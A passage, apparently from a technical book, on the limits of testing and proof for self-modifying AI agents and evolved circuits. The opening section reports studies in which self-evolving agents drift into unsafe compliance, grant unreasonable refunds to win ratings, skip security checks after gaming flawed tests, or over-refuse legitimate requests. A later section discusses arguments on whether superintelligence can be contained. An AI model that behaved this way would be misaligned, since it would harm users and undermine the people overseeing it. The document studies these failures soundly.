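When the tests contain no harmful requests, chance could explain some of the decline in refusals, since a refusal rate of 99% has almost no room to rise and random damage can only lower it. Chance is a weaker explanation for the workflow, whose refusal rate started at 36.3% and still fell. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) identifies a more direct cause. Agents that learn from records of carrying out harmless tasks become more inclined to carry out whatever they are asked. Adding records of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour,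 but the agents then refused too many legitimate requests.

The decline can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every 10 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A tester who stopped at round 50 would have had no warning. Each test used only 10 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

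Warnings in the instructions only partly helped. When the researchers told the programming agent in the first row to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%.

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because agents built on language models behave differently from one run to the next. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each self-modifying agent with one that could not change. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional user with 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and other data. The self-modifying agent first learned from ordinary tasks and feedback. The researchers then stopped it from changing further and gave both agents new tasks that they could complete safely.

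The self-modifying agents completed more tasks than their unchanged counterparts in all but one combination of language model and type of change. But in every combination they also committed safety failures that the unchanged agents avoided, such as passing on private information that the recipient did not need. The experimenters had searched for tasks that would expose such failures, so the results show that self-modification can cause them, but not how often it would in normal use.

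A self-modifying program may keep a flaw after the conditions that produced it are gone. Roesner and Kohno gave three self-modifying systems flawed tests that an agent could pass only by omitting a standard security check. Several of the resulting agents also omitted the check in ordinary tasks where it would have worked. Further evolution on sound tests did not correct this, because those tests did not penalise the omission. The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to affect because its instructions call for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. The experimenters had to change those instructions before its agents began to omit the check.

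Other harmful changes later disappear. *DoppelVet* (2026) describes a loop of ten generations in which each accepted version of the program replaced the previous one. With no monitoring and no way to reverse a change, the system adopted at least one harmful change in 47% of runs. Safety declined at some point in 30% of runs, but was still worse at the end in only 8%. Testing only the final program would therefore have missed most of the runs in which safety declined.

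These studies mostly tested other systems, so their figures do not apply directly to the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors. Zhang and colleagues monitored their agents' code and found no sign of harmful behaviour, but their benchmarks scored only programming. Liu and colleagues did no dedicated safety audit of the agents their system evolved. The published scores show how much those agents improved at programming, but not whether they became more willing to write harmful code.

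## The limits of testing and of general proof

Dedicated safety audits would fill part of this gap. But a circuit or program that passes every test may still misbehave later. Some reasons are practical and depend on how much testing people can do, while others come from the theory of computation.

### More states than anyone can test

Engineers can test a circuit completely if it has few inputs and no memory. A five-bit parity circuit, for example, has only 32 input combinations. If a circuit has memory, its output also depends on what it has stored. A circuit with 100 one-bit memory cells has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. Checking all of them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

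This rules out exhaustive testing but not other ways of establishing how a circuit behaves. A 100-bit counter has just as many states, yet an engineer can predict its behaviour in all of them from the rule that each step adds 1. A circuit may also be unable to reach most of its states, which leaves fewer to check. Designers of conventional circuits usually know of such shortcuts because they built the circuit around them, but somebody has to discover the ones in an evolved circuit.

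The figure of 10^30 also depends on each cell holding either 0 or 1. A circuit without a clock can pass through the voltages in between, so it has no finite list of states to check.

### What a clean test record is worth

A tester who cannot check everything can check a sample. If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n

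If a system fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate that remains reasonably plausible after n tests without a failure. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million tests without a failure.

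To show this for his tone detector, Thompson would have had to play three million tones. At half a second each, that would take 17 days, longer than all the testing in his evolutionary run. A small sample can rule out only high failure rates. When Shao and colleagues checked their customer-service agent with 10 questions at a time, even a perfect result was compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

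The bound applies only if the tests are a random sample of the conditions of use. Three million correctly identified tones at normal laboratory temperature would give no bound for a chip at 43 °C, where the detector did make errors.

The tests must also differ from those used to select the design. Suppose that a search produces 80 programs, each of which fails 5% of tasks. Each has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 tasks in a row, so about four of them will pass all 60 by luck. If the search keeps the highest scorers, it will keep those four, but their perfect scores are no evidence that they are better than the rest.

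Some systems have to be far more reliable than one failure in a million. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a 10-hour mission. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure:

| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
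|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Cost rarely allows more than 10 copies, and a reliable estimate would take more than one failure.

Butler and Finelli examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from debugging, since a program fails less often as its programmers remove bugs. In one program they studied, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

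The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. Testers would therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

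These figures apply to systems that handle many inputs and must almost never fail. If a system received one input a month and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take only 16 days by Butler and Finelli's method, though they warn that slow systems usually take longer to test. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a thousand uses takes only 3,000 tests without a failure. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

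### Failures that arrive late

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that if it changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each stage of a mission, which takes even more testing.

Thompson and Layzell were considering this kind of change when they asked whether the tone detector might misbehave after working normally for a long time. Such a change may be permanent or temporary, and it can happen even in a simple dynamical system, one whose present state determines its next state.

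A single number is enough to show how this happens. Let x change at each step according to the rule

next x = x + x² + ε

where ε is one trillionth. Starting at −0.5, x climbs towards zero and slows down, because x² becomes tiny. It then takes about 3.1 million steps to creep past zero, and for all but about 2,000 of them it is within 0.001 of zero. A tester who watched the first million steps would conclude that it had settled. Near the end it climbs from 0.1 to more than 1 in about a dozen steps and keeps growing. In a real circuit, some other component might then push the value back to where it started, and the long quiet period would begin again.

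Evolution is poorly suited to catching such behaviour. Testing is usually the slowest part of the search, so experimenters keep each test short. A circuit that would change its behaviour after an hour then gets the same score as one that never would. Even a day-long test, more than 17,000 times as long as one of Thompson's five-second tests, would not show how a circuit behaves in its second week.

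Thompson and Layzell's argument shows that late changes are possible, not that they are common. Analysis can sometimes rule them out. For the tone detector, it ruled out late changes while a tone was playing.

### Rice's theorem

These limits on testing can't be avoided with a general checker that reads the code of any other program and determines how it will behave, because no such checker can exist. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the text, such as whether the code contains a particular instruction.

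The proof builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing had shown that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop. The second program would run forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs forever", so either prediction would be wrong.

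Now suppose that someone has a perfect checker for a behavioural property, such as whether a program ever opens a certain valve. That person could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program A and any input for it.
2. Write a new program, T, which first runs A on that input, with no access to the valve, and then opens the valve.
3. T opens the valve only if A stops, because otherwise T never reaches its second step.
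4. Give the code of T to the checker. If it answers that T opens the valve, A stops; if not, A runs forever.

Nobody has to run T, so the checker would settle every case of the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the checker cannot exist. The same construction works for other properties, with another suitable behaviour in place of opening the valve.

The theorem applies only to a single method that works for all programs, which is narrower than people often assume. Rice himself added that there will be "special methods for particular functions". An engineer can prove that a particular program never opens the valve, and can write programs in a restricted form that makes such proofs easier. The theorem also allows for a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Such a checker can be right whenever it approves a program, but it will reject some programs that are safe.

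The theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited memory. A digital circuit has a fixed number of states, so if its input stays constant, it must eventually repeat a state and then loop forever. Questions about its logic are therefore decidable in principle. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about neural networks that perform a fixed number of operations. If the input has L bits, someone could in principle check all 2^L inputs.

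This is seldom feasible in practice, for the same reason as with the 100 memory cells. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer exhaustively would take a much bigger one, which would itself need checking. Even a complete check of a circuit like Thompson's would cover only the logic diagram, and his detector depended on a physical effect that the diagram left out.

### Two arguments that prediction or control is impossible

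Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof that no person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human. A person who could do this could also make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

This shows at most that nobody can predict every decision unaided. A beginner can foresee some of a chess champion's moves, and a person with a copy of the program can run it to see what it does, without being any smarter. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction remains possible and that outcomes can be easier to predict than actions. The developers of a strong chess program did not know its next move, but they could expect it to try to win. Yampolskiy also quotes Michael Nielsen's reply that the laws of physics let people rule out some futures.

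Yampolskiy's proof does not support his further conclusion that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible forever, because a person can limit what a system does without foreseeing its choices. For example, a chess server that rejects illegal moves guarantees that every move played is legal, however brilliant the player. The proof leaves open the problem of setting such limits. It also has little bearing on evolved hardware, since Thompson's circuit puzzled experts even though it had only 32 cells and no intelligence. A better explanation for such cases, which Yampolskiy quotes, is that a system may be less capable than people overall but search among options that they find hard to think about.

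Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the construction from the proof of Rice's theorem, with harm to humans in place of the valve. They consider a containment system that lets a program run only if a checker has found that the program will do no harm. No checker can decide this for every program. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and conclude that perfect containment is impossible.

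*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the theorem but disputes its application. It argues that people want to know about one particular system, which they could build so that it does not run arbitrary programs. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

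Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, and that such programs would be no use against epidemics, poverty or climate change. Computability theory cannot establish that claim about usefulness. One of their own examples also now supports the objection. They noted that about 40 very simple machines, each with five internal states, seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration proved whether each remaining five-state machine eventually stops, and checked the proof by computer, although no method can do this for machines of every size.

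The suggestion that a system should not run arbitrary programs is harder to apply to self-modifying software. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes and runs Python code, and banning new code would remove the ability that makes it useful. A limit on running time is a milder restriction. Melo and colleagues explain that a language model may be guaranteed to halt after every answer, but putting it in an open-ended loop, as an agent does, removes that guarantee. A hard limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee and makes the system's properties decidable again, though deciding them may take impractically long.

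The two sides are closer on practical matters. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate, and CSER warns that complex programs may still have consequences that are hard to predict. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argued from the work of Gödel and Turing that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general systems. CSER's distinction applies here too. A limit on controlling such systems in general does not prevent people from proving a particular property of a system they have designed for that purpose.

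### Risk that accumulates over changes

Even a sound proof or a long test record applies only to the version that people examined. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each self-modification has an independent 1% chance of breaking some safety property. The chance that at least one of 80 modifications breaks it is

1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 55%

To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk per modification would have to be below about 1 in 8,000. To show this from test results alone, people would need to examine about 24,000 comparable modifications (by the 3/n rule) and find that none broke the property.

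Real modifications are unlikely to be independent. The same language model may write all of them and make the same mistake repeatedly, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs. One change can also make the next more dangerous, for example by weakening a test that later versions have to pass.

If the risks are not independent, an average risk of 1% per modification over 80 modifications can give anywhere from a 1% to an 80% chance of at least one break. The chance is 1% if one system in a hundred breaks the property at every modification and the others never do. It is 80% if no system breaks the property more than once. Correlated mistakes can therefore make a break less likely across a whole run, although they make voting between program versions less reliable.

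The calculation also counts a property as broken even if it later recovers, as safety did in most of the *DoppelVet* runs where it had declined. Whether a temporary break matters depends on what the system does before it recovers. A branching search complicates the calculation because a program inherits only the changes made by its own ancestors. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 designs, for example, did not form a single line of descent.

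## Evolving for robustness and restricting the search

Experimenters can address some of these limits during the search. They can score each candidate under varied conditions, so that a design that works only on one chip or at one temperature scores badly. They can also restrict the search to types of circuit whose behavior engineers can already predict.

### Scoring on several chips at once

Thompson proposed varied testing in the paper that introduced his tone detector. The detector worked over the whole range of temperatures that occurred during its evolution, so he hoped that a wider range of test conditions would produce a more tolerant circuit. He planned to use about ten chips of the same model, from separate manufacturing batches so that they would differ as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and the chips' supply voltages would vary within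 the permitted range. Each candidate would run on all the chips at once, so testing would take no longer than before.

With ten chips, a mutation that exploits a quirk of one chip helps in only one test, while a mutation that exploits a property shared by all the chips helps in all ten. Thompson thought this could make general solutions easier for evolution to find than specialised ones. He was not certain this would work, because no set of chips can cover every combination of conditions.

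Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, pursued the plan with an apparatus he called the Evolvatron. Two years later, Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, returned to the task of telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A student report on their experiment, by Silva, Floriano and Goldman (2009), in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, describes the set-up. Each candidate ran on four XC6216 chips, which had different manufacturers, temperatures, power supplies and connections to the computer. It also occupied a different region on each chip. The score for one chip was

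chip score = 1/(2T) × | (sum of i over the 1 kHz tones) − (sum of i over the 10 kHz tones) | − P

where T is the number of test tones, i is the average output voltage during a tone, and P is a penalty for unwanted switching. The penalty depended on how often the output fell from high to low during a tone, ignoring the first fall. Its weight started at zero, so a circuit with a messy output could still make progress early in the search.

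A candidate's fitness was its lowest score on any of the four chips. Suppose one circuit scores 1.0 on three chips and 0 on the fourth, while another scores 0.6 on all four. The first has the higher average (0.75 against 0.6), but the second has the higher fitness (0.6 against 0) because it works on all four chips.

According to Silva and colleagues, the final circuit worked on all the chips and in all the conditions the experimenters tried. It produced no unwanted switching in 24 hours and still worked at −50 °C. Its one weakness was that it needed several input cycles to respond to a change of tone. Silva and colleagues do not distinguish the conditions used for scoring from new ones, so their account shows that a single design can tolerate a wide range of conditions, but not how well it would work on a chip that played no part in its evolution.

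### The clock that evolution chose to use

Thompson and Layzell also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which the original detector had lacked. The search could clock any cell or leave it unclocked. Gordon and Bentley report that the final circuit used the clock. No simulation had ever reproduced the original detector, but they report that a digital simulation of the final circuit behaved exactly as the real circuit did.

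The simulation needed only ideal 0s and 1s and the delay of each component, with no fine adjustment, though it ran more than 60,000 times slower than the chip. It also made the circuit much easier to analyse. Three cells formed an oscillator whose final state depended on the tone, and the other cells mostly adjusted the timing of its feedback. The simulator found a timing risk in only one cell, where a signal could change too close to a clock tick for the result to be certain, which would give an engineer a place to start improving the circuit.

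The search rules did not require a digital circuit. Selection for robustness probably favoured one because 0s and 1s mean the same thing on every chip, while stray capacitances differ. But the simulation also showed many brief signals that die away before they matter. Thompson therefore suggested that evolution can find circuits that are digital, and therefore robust, but that human designers would not consider.

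The experiment changed two things at once, the test conditions and the availability of a clock, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

### Varying the inputs and adding faults

Varied testing does not always lead to a general solution. Gordon and Bentley describe experiments in which Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. The circuit has only 64 possible inputs. When the search scored candidates on a fixed subset of those inputs, it never found a circuit that was right for the rest. Drawing a new random subset every generation did not help. Circuits that calculated square roots did better, as long as the inputs left out of testing affected only the least significant digits.

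Temperature is easier to sample than inputs. A circuit that works at 20 °C and 40 °C will usually work at 30 °C, because the properties of its components change gradually with temperature. But a multiplier that gives the right answers for 3 × 5 and 3 × 7 may still give any answer for 3 × 6.

Component faults are harder to sample than temperatures, because one fault may be harmless and the next disabling. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson (1995) inverted each of the 32 bits of memory in his evolved robot controller, one at a time, to imitate faults. He ran the controller 16 times per fault for 90 seconds each, which adds up to almost 13 hours, too long to repeat for every candidate in a search. Testing each candidate with a few random faults is quicker, but some candidates may win only because their tests missed the faults that would have harmed them.

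Thompson suggested evolving the faults as well. A fault would score well if it disrupted many controllers, so testing would concentrate on current weaknesses. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis had already used this method to find difficult test cases for evolved sorting programs. However, controllers may lose their tolerance of old faults as they adapt to new ones, and the two populations may then cycle without making progress.

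Some fault tolerance arises without any special tests. Thompson illustrated this with strings of five bits. The string 00000 scored 10, but flipping one, two or three of its bits reduced the score to 0. The string 11111 scored 9, and still scored 5 after any one of its bits was flipped. A population that started entirely as copies of 00000 had nearly always moved to the region around 11111 after 200 generations, because mutation did less damage to offspring there. In the robot controller, a faulty memory bit has the same effect as a mutation, so selection should also favour some tolerance of such faults. The effect may be small, since on more typical random problems mutations harmed evolved solutions only 5% less than equally good solutions found by exhaustive search.

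Later researchers made fault tolerance an explicit goal. *Evolutionary Synthesis of Failure-Resilient Analog Circuits* (2022), for example, describes a search for circuits that calculate square roots and logarithms and can withstand the failure of a component.

### Scoring in simulation and on hardware

Testing on several chips penalises designs that depend on one particular chip, but not designs that depend on something all the chips share. Mixtrinsic evolution, which researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) proposed in 2000, uses both simulated and physical tests. If a candidate must pass both, a design that exploits an error in the simulator fails on the chip, and one that exploits an unknown property of the chip fails in the simulator.

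Engineers can then study the surviving design in the simulator with some confidence that the chip will behave the same way. But the search loses any circuit that makes good use of physical effects the simulator leaves out. Thompson's original detector, for example, would have failed.

Detailed simulation is also slow. In *Evolvable Hardware*, Stoica gives the example of a circuit that converts analogue signals to digital ones 100,000 times a second. The chip responds in 10 microseconds, while simulating the response takes at least a second. A million tests would take 10 seconds on the chip and more than 11 days in a simulator that runs them one at a time.

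### Rules that limit the search

Engineers can also exclude unpredictable circuits from the start. The common restrictions differ in how much they exclude:

| Restriction | What becomes more predictable | What the search gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No configuration that can damage the chip | The hardware survives every test | Very little |
| No feedback | The output depends only on the current input | Memory, counters and oscillators |
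| Compulsory clock | Signals settle before the next step | Unclocked timing, and often some speed or compactness |
| Larger building blocks | Each block has a known function | New uses of the parts inside a block |
| Hardware description code instead of raw bits | Standard software builds the circuit by standard rules | Direct control of cells and wires |

Stoica recommends designing chips for evolution so that no configuration in the search space can damage them. Thompson's chip already had this property, which protects the equipment but does not ensure that a circuit will do its job.

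Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, banned feedback so that they could test candidate circuits in simulation. Gordon and Bentley explain that the laboratory's chip could be reprogrammed only about 10,000 times before wearing out, so a search as long as Thompson's would have used up 25 chips. Without feedback, a circuit's final output cannot depend on exactly when signals arrive, so the real chip gives the same output as the simulated one after a short delay. The researchers later evolved a circuit with four internal states by adding memory in a controlled form.

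A clock makes circuits with memory predictable in the same way. If every part settles before the next tick, the manufacturer's guarantees for temperature and voltage apply, and the design should work on any chip of that type.

Using larger blocks lets the search work with predictable parts. *A VHDL Core for Intrinsic Evolution of Discrete Time Filters with Signal Feedback* describes a filter that Gwaltney, at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, evolved from blocks that process signals in separate time steps. The 2025 experiment that evolved neural networks to control a combustion engine restricted its search in a similar way, to networks rather than arbitrary circuits.

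The strictest approach is to search only hardware description code. Mutation changes the text of a program, and ordinary design software turns the program into a circuit. The circuit then follows the usual electrical rules, although the program may still be hard to understand. Gordon and Bentley object that hardware description languages leave much of what a circuit can do unused.

### Freedom or constraint

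Thompson argued that the usual rules exist because of human limits. To design a circuit like his detector on paper, an engineer would have to solve equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon, whereas a search only requires measuring the result. Thompson traced the idea of letting a few components interact freely back to the robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter built in 1949. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) add in *Explorations in design space* that conventional methods leave out most possible circuits, so there may be better designs among them.

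Rules may even make the search harder. Thompson and Layzell (1999), in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, point out that conventional structures come from planning a whole system and then dividing it up, and may be difficult to improve through small changes.

Engineers who favor constraining the search argue that a compact circuit has little value if it works on only one chip. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that the frequencies of evolved oscillators varied with temperature and from chip to chip. A designer who follows the design rules can rely on the manufacturer's guarantees instead of testing every copy.

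A restricted search can also produce new designs. Miller and his colleagues evolved circuits from ordinary logic gates and selectors without feedback, and some of their multipliers were much more compact than conventional ones. They also compared evolved one-bit and two-bit adders and identified the principle behind them, a standard way of carrying digits from one column to the next that nobody had built into the search.

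The four-chip experiment narrows the disagreement, because a free search with demanding tests produced a circuit that engineers could simulate. But when the clock is optional, someone must analyse each circuit to find out whether it ignores the clock. With a compulsory clock and proper timing checks, engineers know in advance that the circuit will behave digitally. For a product that must work on thousands of chips, that assurance will usually be worth some extra components. Thompson's approach makes more sense where space or power is very scarce, or where the goal is to discover new kinds of circuit.

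### Repairing circuits in extreme heat

Evolution can also continue after a system enters service and find a new circuit when conditions change or a part fails. Thompson introduced a permanent memory fault into his robot controller and continued the evolution, which handled the faulty bit like any other component. The population recovered its earlier performance after ten more generations.

NASA was interested in this ability because spacecraft have little room for spare parts. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues at JPL used a custom chip with 64 cells, each containing 14 transistors and 44 switches. They evolved a circuit at room temperature, heated the chip with a jet of hot air until the circuit failed, and restarted the search on the hot chip. This restored a rectifier (a circuit that passes only half of each wave) at 280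 °C and an amplifier at 245 °C.

A third circuit, a filter that should pass a 1 kHz tone and suppress a 10 kHz one, recovered only partly. Their measurements, converted from decibels, were as follows:

| Circuit and temperature | Strength of 1 kHz output relative to input | Strength of 10 kHz output relative to input | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter, 27 °C | 1.5 | 0.28 | 5.4 |
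| Original filter, 230 °C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| Re-evolved filter, 230 °C | 1.1 | 0.52 | 2.2 |

The new filter restored most of the wanted tone's strength but let through more of the unwanted tone than the failing filter had. It was an improvement mainly because the wanted tone was so much stronger.

Above 280 °C, the chip's switches stopped responding to their control signals, so the search could no longer change the circuit. Keymeulen and colleagues kept the processor that ran the search at room temperature, but on a real mission the same heat or radiation might damage both the processor and the chip. *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers* (Kumar, 2005) identifies this as a remaining problem and describes tests of supporting components from −180 to 120 °C.

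A search during the mission may not always be necessary. Tech Briefs describes a plan to evolve several circuits, each for a small part of the temperature range. Engineers could evolve and test these before launch, so the spacecraft would only have to switch between them. This is more predictable than evolving an unfamiliar circuit far from Earth, but it covers only the conditions the engineers foresaw. Gordon and Bentley cite Stoica and colleagues' view that critical spacecraft controls could not realistically evolve during a mission, because nobody had a way to validate the results. The JPL group concentrated on less critical systems such as sensors.

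### Recovery before a deadline

Greenwood argues in *On the Practicality of Using Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method* that a repair method must restore the required function before the fault causes serious harm.

Greenwood considers a satellite whose antenna controller has drifted with age. A search with 100 candidates and 500 generations has to test 50,000 circuits. Loading each one takes 3.8 milliseconds and measuring its response takes 625, so the total time is

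50,000 × 0.6288 seconds = 31,440 seconds ≈ 8.7 hours

Suppose the satellite communicates with the ground every ten hours and may miss one session but not two in a row. If a fault occurs just before a session, the controller has about ten hours to recover, and the search finishes in time. With sessions every six hours, the search would finish too late. Greenwood notes that some control systems need two minutes to settle after each test, which would make the same search take 69 days.

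Even if engineers can calculate how long an evolutionary search will run, they can't be sure it will find a working circuit, because the search is random. If they stop it after 500 generations, it may not have succeeded, and if they let it continue until it succeeds, there is no limit on how long it will take. They can estimate the chance of success by repeating the search with many simulated faults, but the estimate depends on how well those faults represent the ones that occur in practice. A stored backup circuit can provide a firmer guarantee for faults they have anticipated.

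### An evolved antenna in orbit

NASA has flown evolved hardware that did not have to adapt in service. In March 2006 it launched the Space Technology 5 satellites, each with two antennas for communicating with ground stations. One was a standard helical antenna, and the other had an odd shape that an evolutionary search had found. The mission needed an antenna with a wide beam that also worked well at two frequencies, one for sending and one for receiving. The evolved antennas were the first artificially evolved objects to fly in space, and NASA later used others on a lunar orbiter.

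Engineers could qualify such an antenna with ordinary tests, without explaining why its shape worked. They could measure its signal in different directions and at the required frequencies, then check that it survived vibration, heat and cold. The antenna is a fixed piece of metal with no memory or switching, so its response does not depend on earlier signals. The response also changes gradually with direction and frequency, so engineers can estimate it fairly well between closely spaced measurements. In a logic circuit, by contrast, changing a single input bit can change every bit of the output.

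## Proving that an evolved circuit computes the right function

Testing a logic circuit on a few inputs shows little about how it handles the others, but engineers can sometimes prove what it does for every input. If a digital circuit has no feedback, its output depends only on its current input, so a computer can check it against a trusted design without anyone understanding the wiring. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because such a circuit has only finitely many possible inputs.

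### A circuit as a list of numbers

Most of this work uses Cartesian genetic programming, a search method that Julian Miller introduced. It encodes a circuit as a grid of numbered gates. Three integers describe each gate. The first two identify the inputs or earlier gates that feed it, and the third identifies its function from a fixed list. A few integers at the end identify the gates that supply the outputs. Signals can only run forwards, so the circuit cannot contain a loop.

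A one-bit full adder makes a small example. It adds three bits, A, B and C, where C is the carry from the previous column, and outputs a sum bit and a new carry. Number the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and let the function codes 0, 1 and 2 stand for AND, OR and exclusive-or (XOR). One genotype that works is

(0, 1, 2) (0, 2, 2) (3, 4, 0) (0, 5, 2) (1, 4, 2) (7, 6)

The first group describes gate 3, the next gate 4, and so on:

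- Gate 3 = A XOR B
- Gate 4 = A XOR C
- Gate 5 = gate 3 AND gate 4
- Gate 6 = A XOR gate 5, which is the carry
- Gate 7 = B XOR gate 4, which is the sum

Textbooks usually build the carry from AND and OR gates, so an engineer might not recognise this circuit as an adder.

A mutation changes one or more of the integers. It may disconnect a gate from the outputs, but the gate stays in the genotype, where later mutations can alter and reconnect it. In each generation, the search makes one or a few mutated copies of the current circuit and replaces it with a copy that scores at least as well, if any does.

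### Comparing two adders

Equivalence checking proves that two circuits give the same output for every input. The checker feeds the same inputs to the evolved circuit and to a trusted reference. It joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 only if they differ, and combines the results with an OR gate. The combined circuit, called a miter, has a single output that is 1 for exactly those inputs on which the two circuits disagree.

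The table compares a correct adder with the evolved one, and with a mutant in which gate 6 has changed from XOR to OR.

| A, B, C | Reference (sum, carry) | Evolved circuit | Mutant | Miter output for the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
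| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The evolved circuit agrees with the reference in all eight rows, which proves it correct. The mutant is wrong in only one row, where it adds 1, 0 and 0 and gets 3, so a tester who tried only the other seven rows would have missed the error.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Every extra input doubles the number of rows in a circuit's truth table. The benchmark circuit ex4p has 128 inputs and so 2^128 rows, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

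A satisfiability solver avoids listing the rows. It is a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that meet a set of conditions, called clauses. Each gate turns into a few clauses. For a gate y = x₁ AND x₂ they are

(y or not x₁ or not x₂) and (not y or x₁) and (not y or x₂)

which hold together only when y has the value that the gate would give it. The number of clauses grows with the number of gates, whereas the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of inputs. One more condition requires the miter's output to be 1. If the solver finds values that satisfy everything, they include an input on which the circuits differ. If it establishes that no such values exist, the circuits are equivalent.

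The solver avoids checking every row separately by reasoning about many rows at once. Suppose it tries A = 0 and B = 0 in the evolved adder. Gate 3 must then be 0, so gate 5 is 0 and the carry is 0, whatever C is. The reference gives the same carry, so the solver has checked the carry for two rows at once. In a large circuit, a single step of this kind may exclude a huge number of rows. Modern solvers also record combinations that led to a contradiction so that they don't explore them again.

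Vasicek and Sekanina (2011), in *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware*, measured the difference on parity circuits:

| Inputs | Time to simulate every row | Time for the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 ms | 0.35 ms |
| 18 | 1.2 ms | 0.72 ms |
| 24 | 139 ms | 0.90 ms |
| 32 | About 57 seconds (extrapolated) | 1.35 ms |

Plain simulation is faster than the solver for small circuits. Even for large ones, the solver isn't always faster, because no known method is quick for every circuit. Multipliers, for example, are notoriously hard to verify.

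### Putting the proof inside the search

Vasicek and Sekanina ran the solver on candidates as the search produced them. If the solver ran only at the end, a search might take days to produce a design that fails. They started from a correct circuit made by conventional design software and tried to shrink it. They gave the worst possible score to any candidate that was not equivalent to the original, and scored the rest by their number of gates. Every circuit that survived was therefore provably correct, so engineers could stop the search at any time and use the current one.

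They gave each run 12 hours on one 2.4 GHz processor. These are some of their best results from 100 runs per circuit:

| Circuit | Inputs | Gates at the start | Gates after 12 hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
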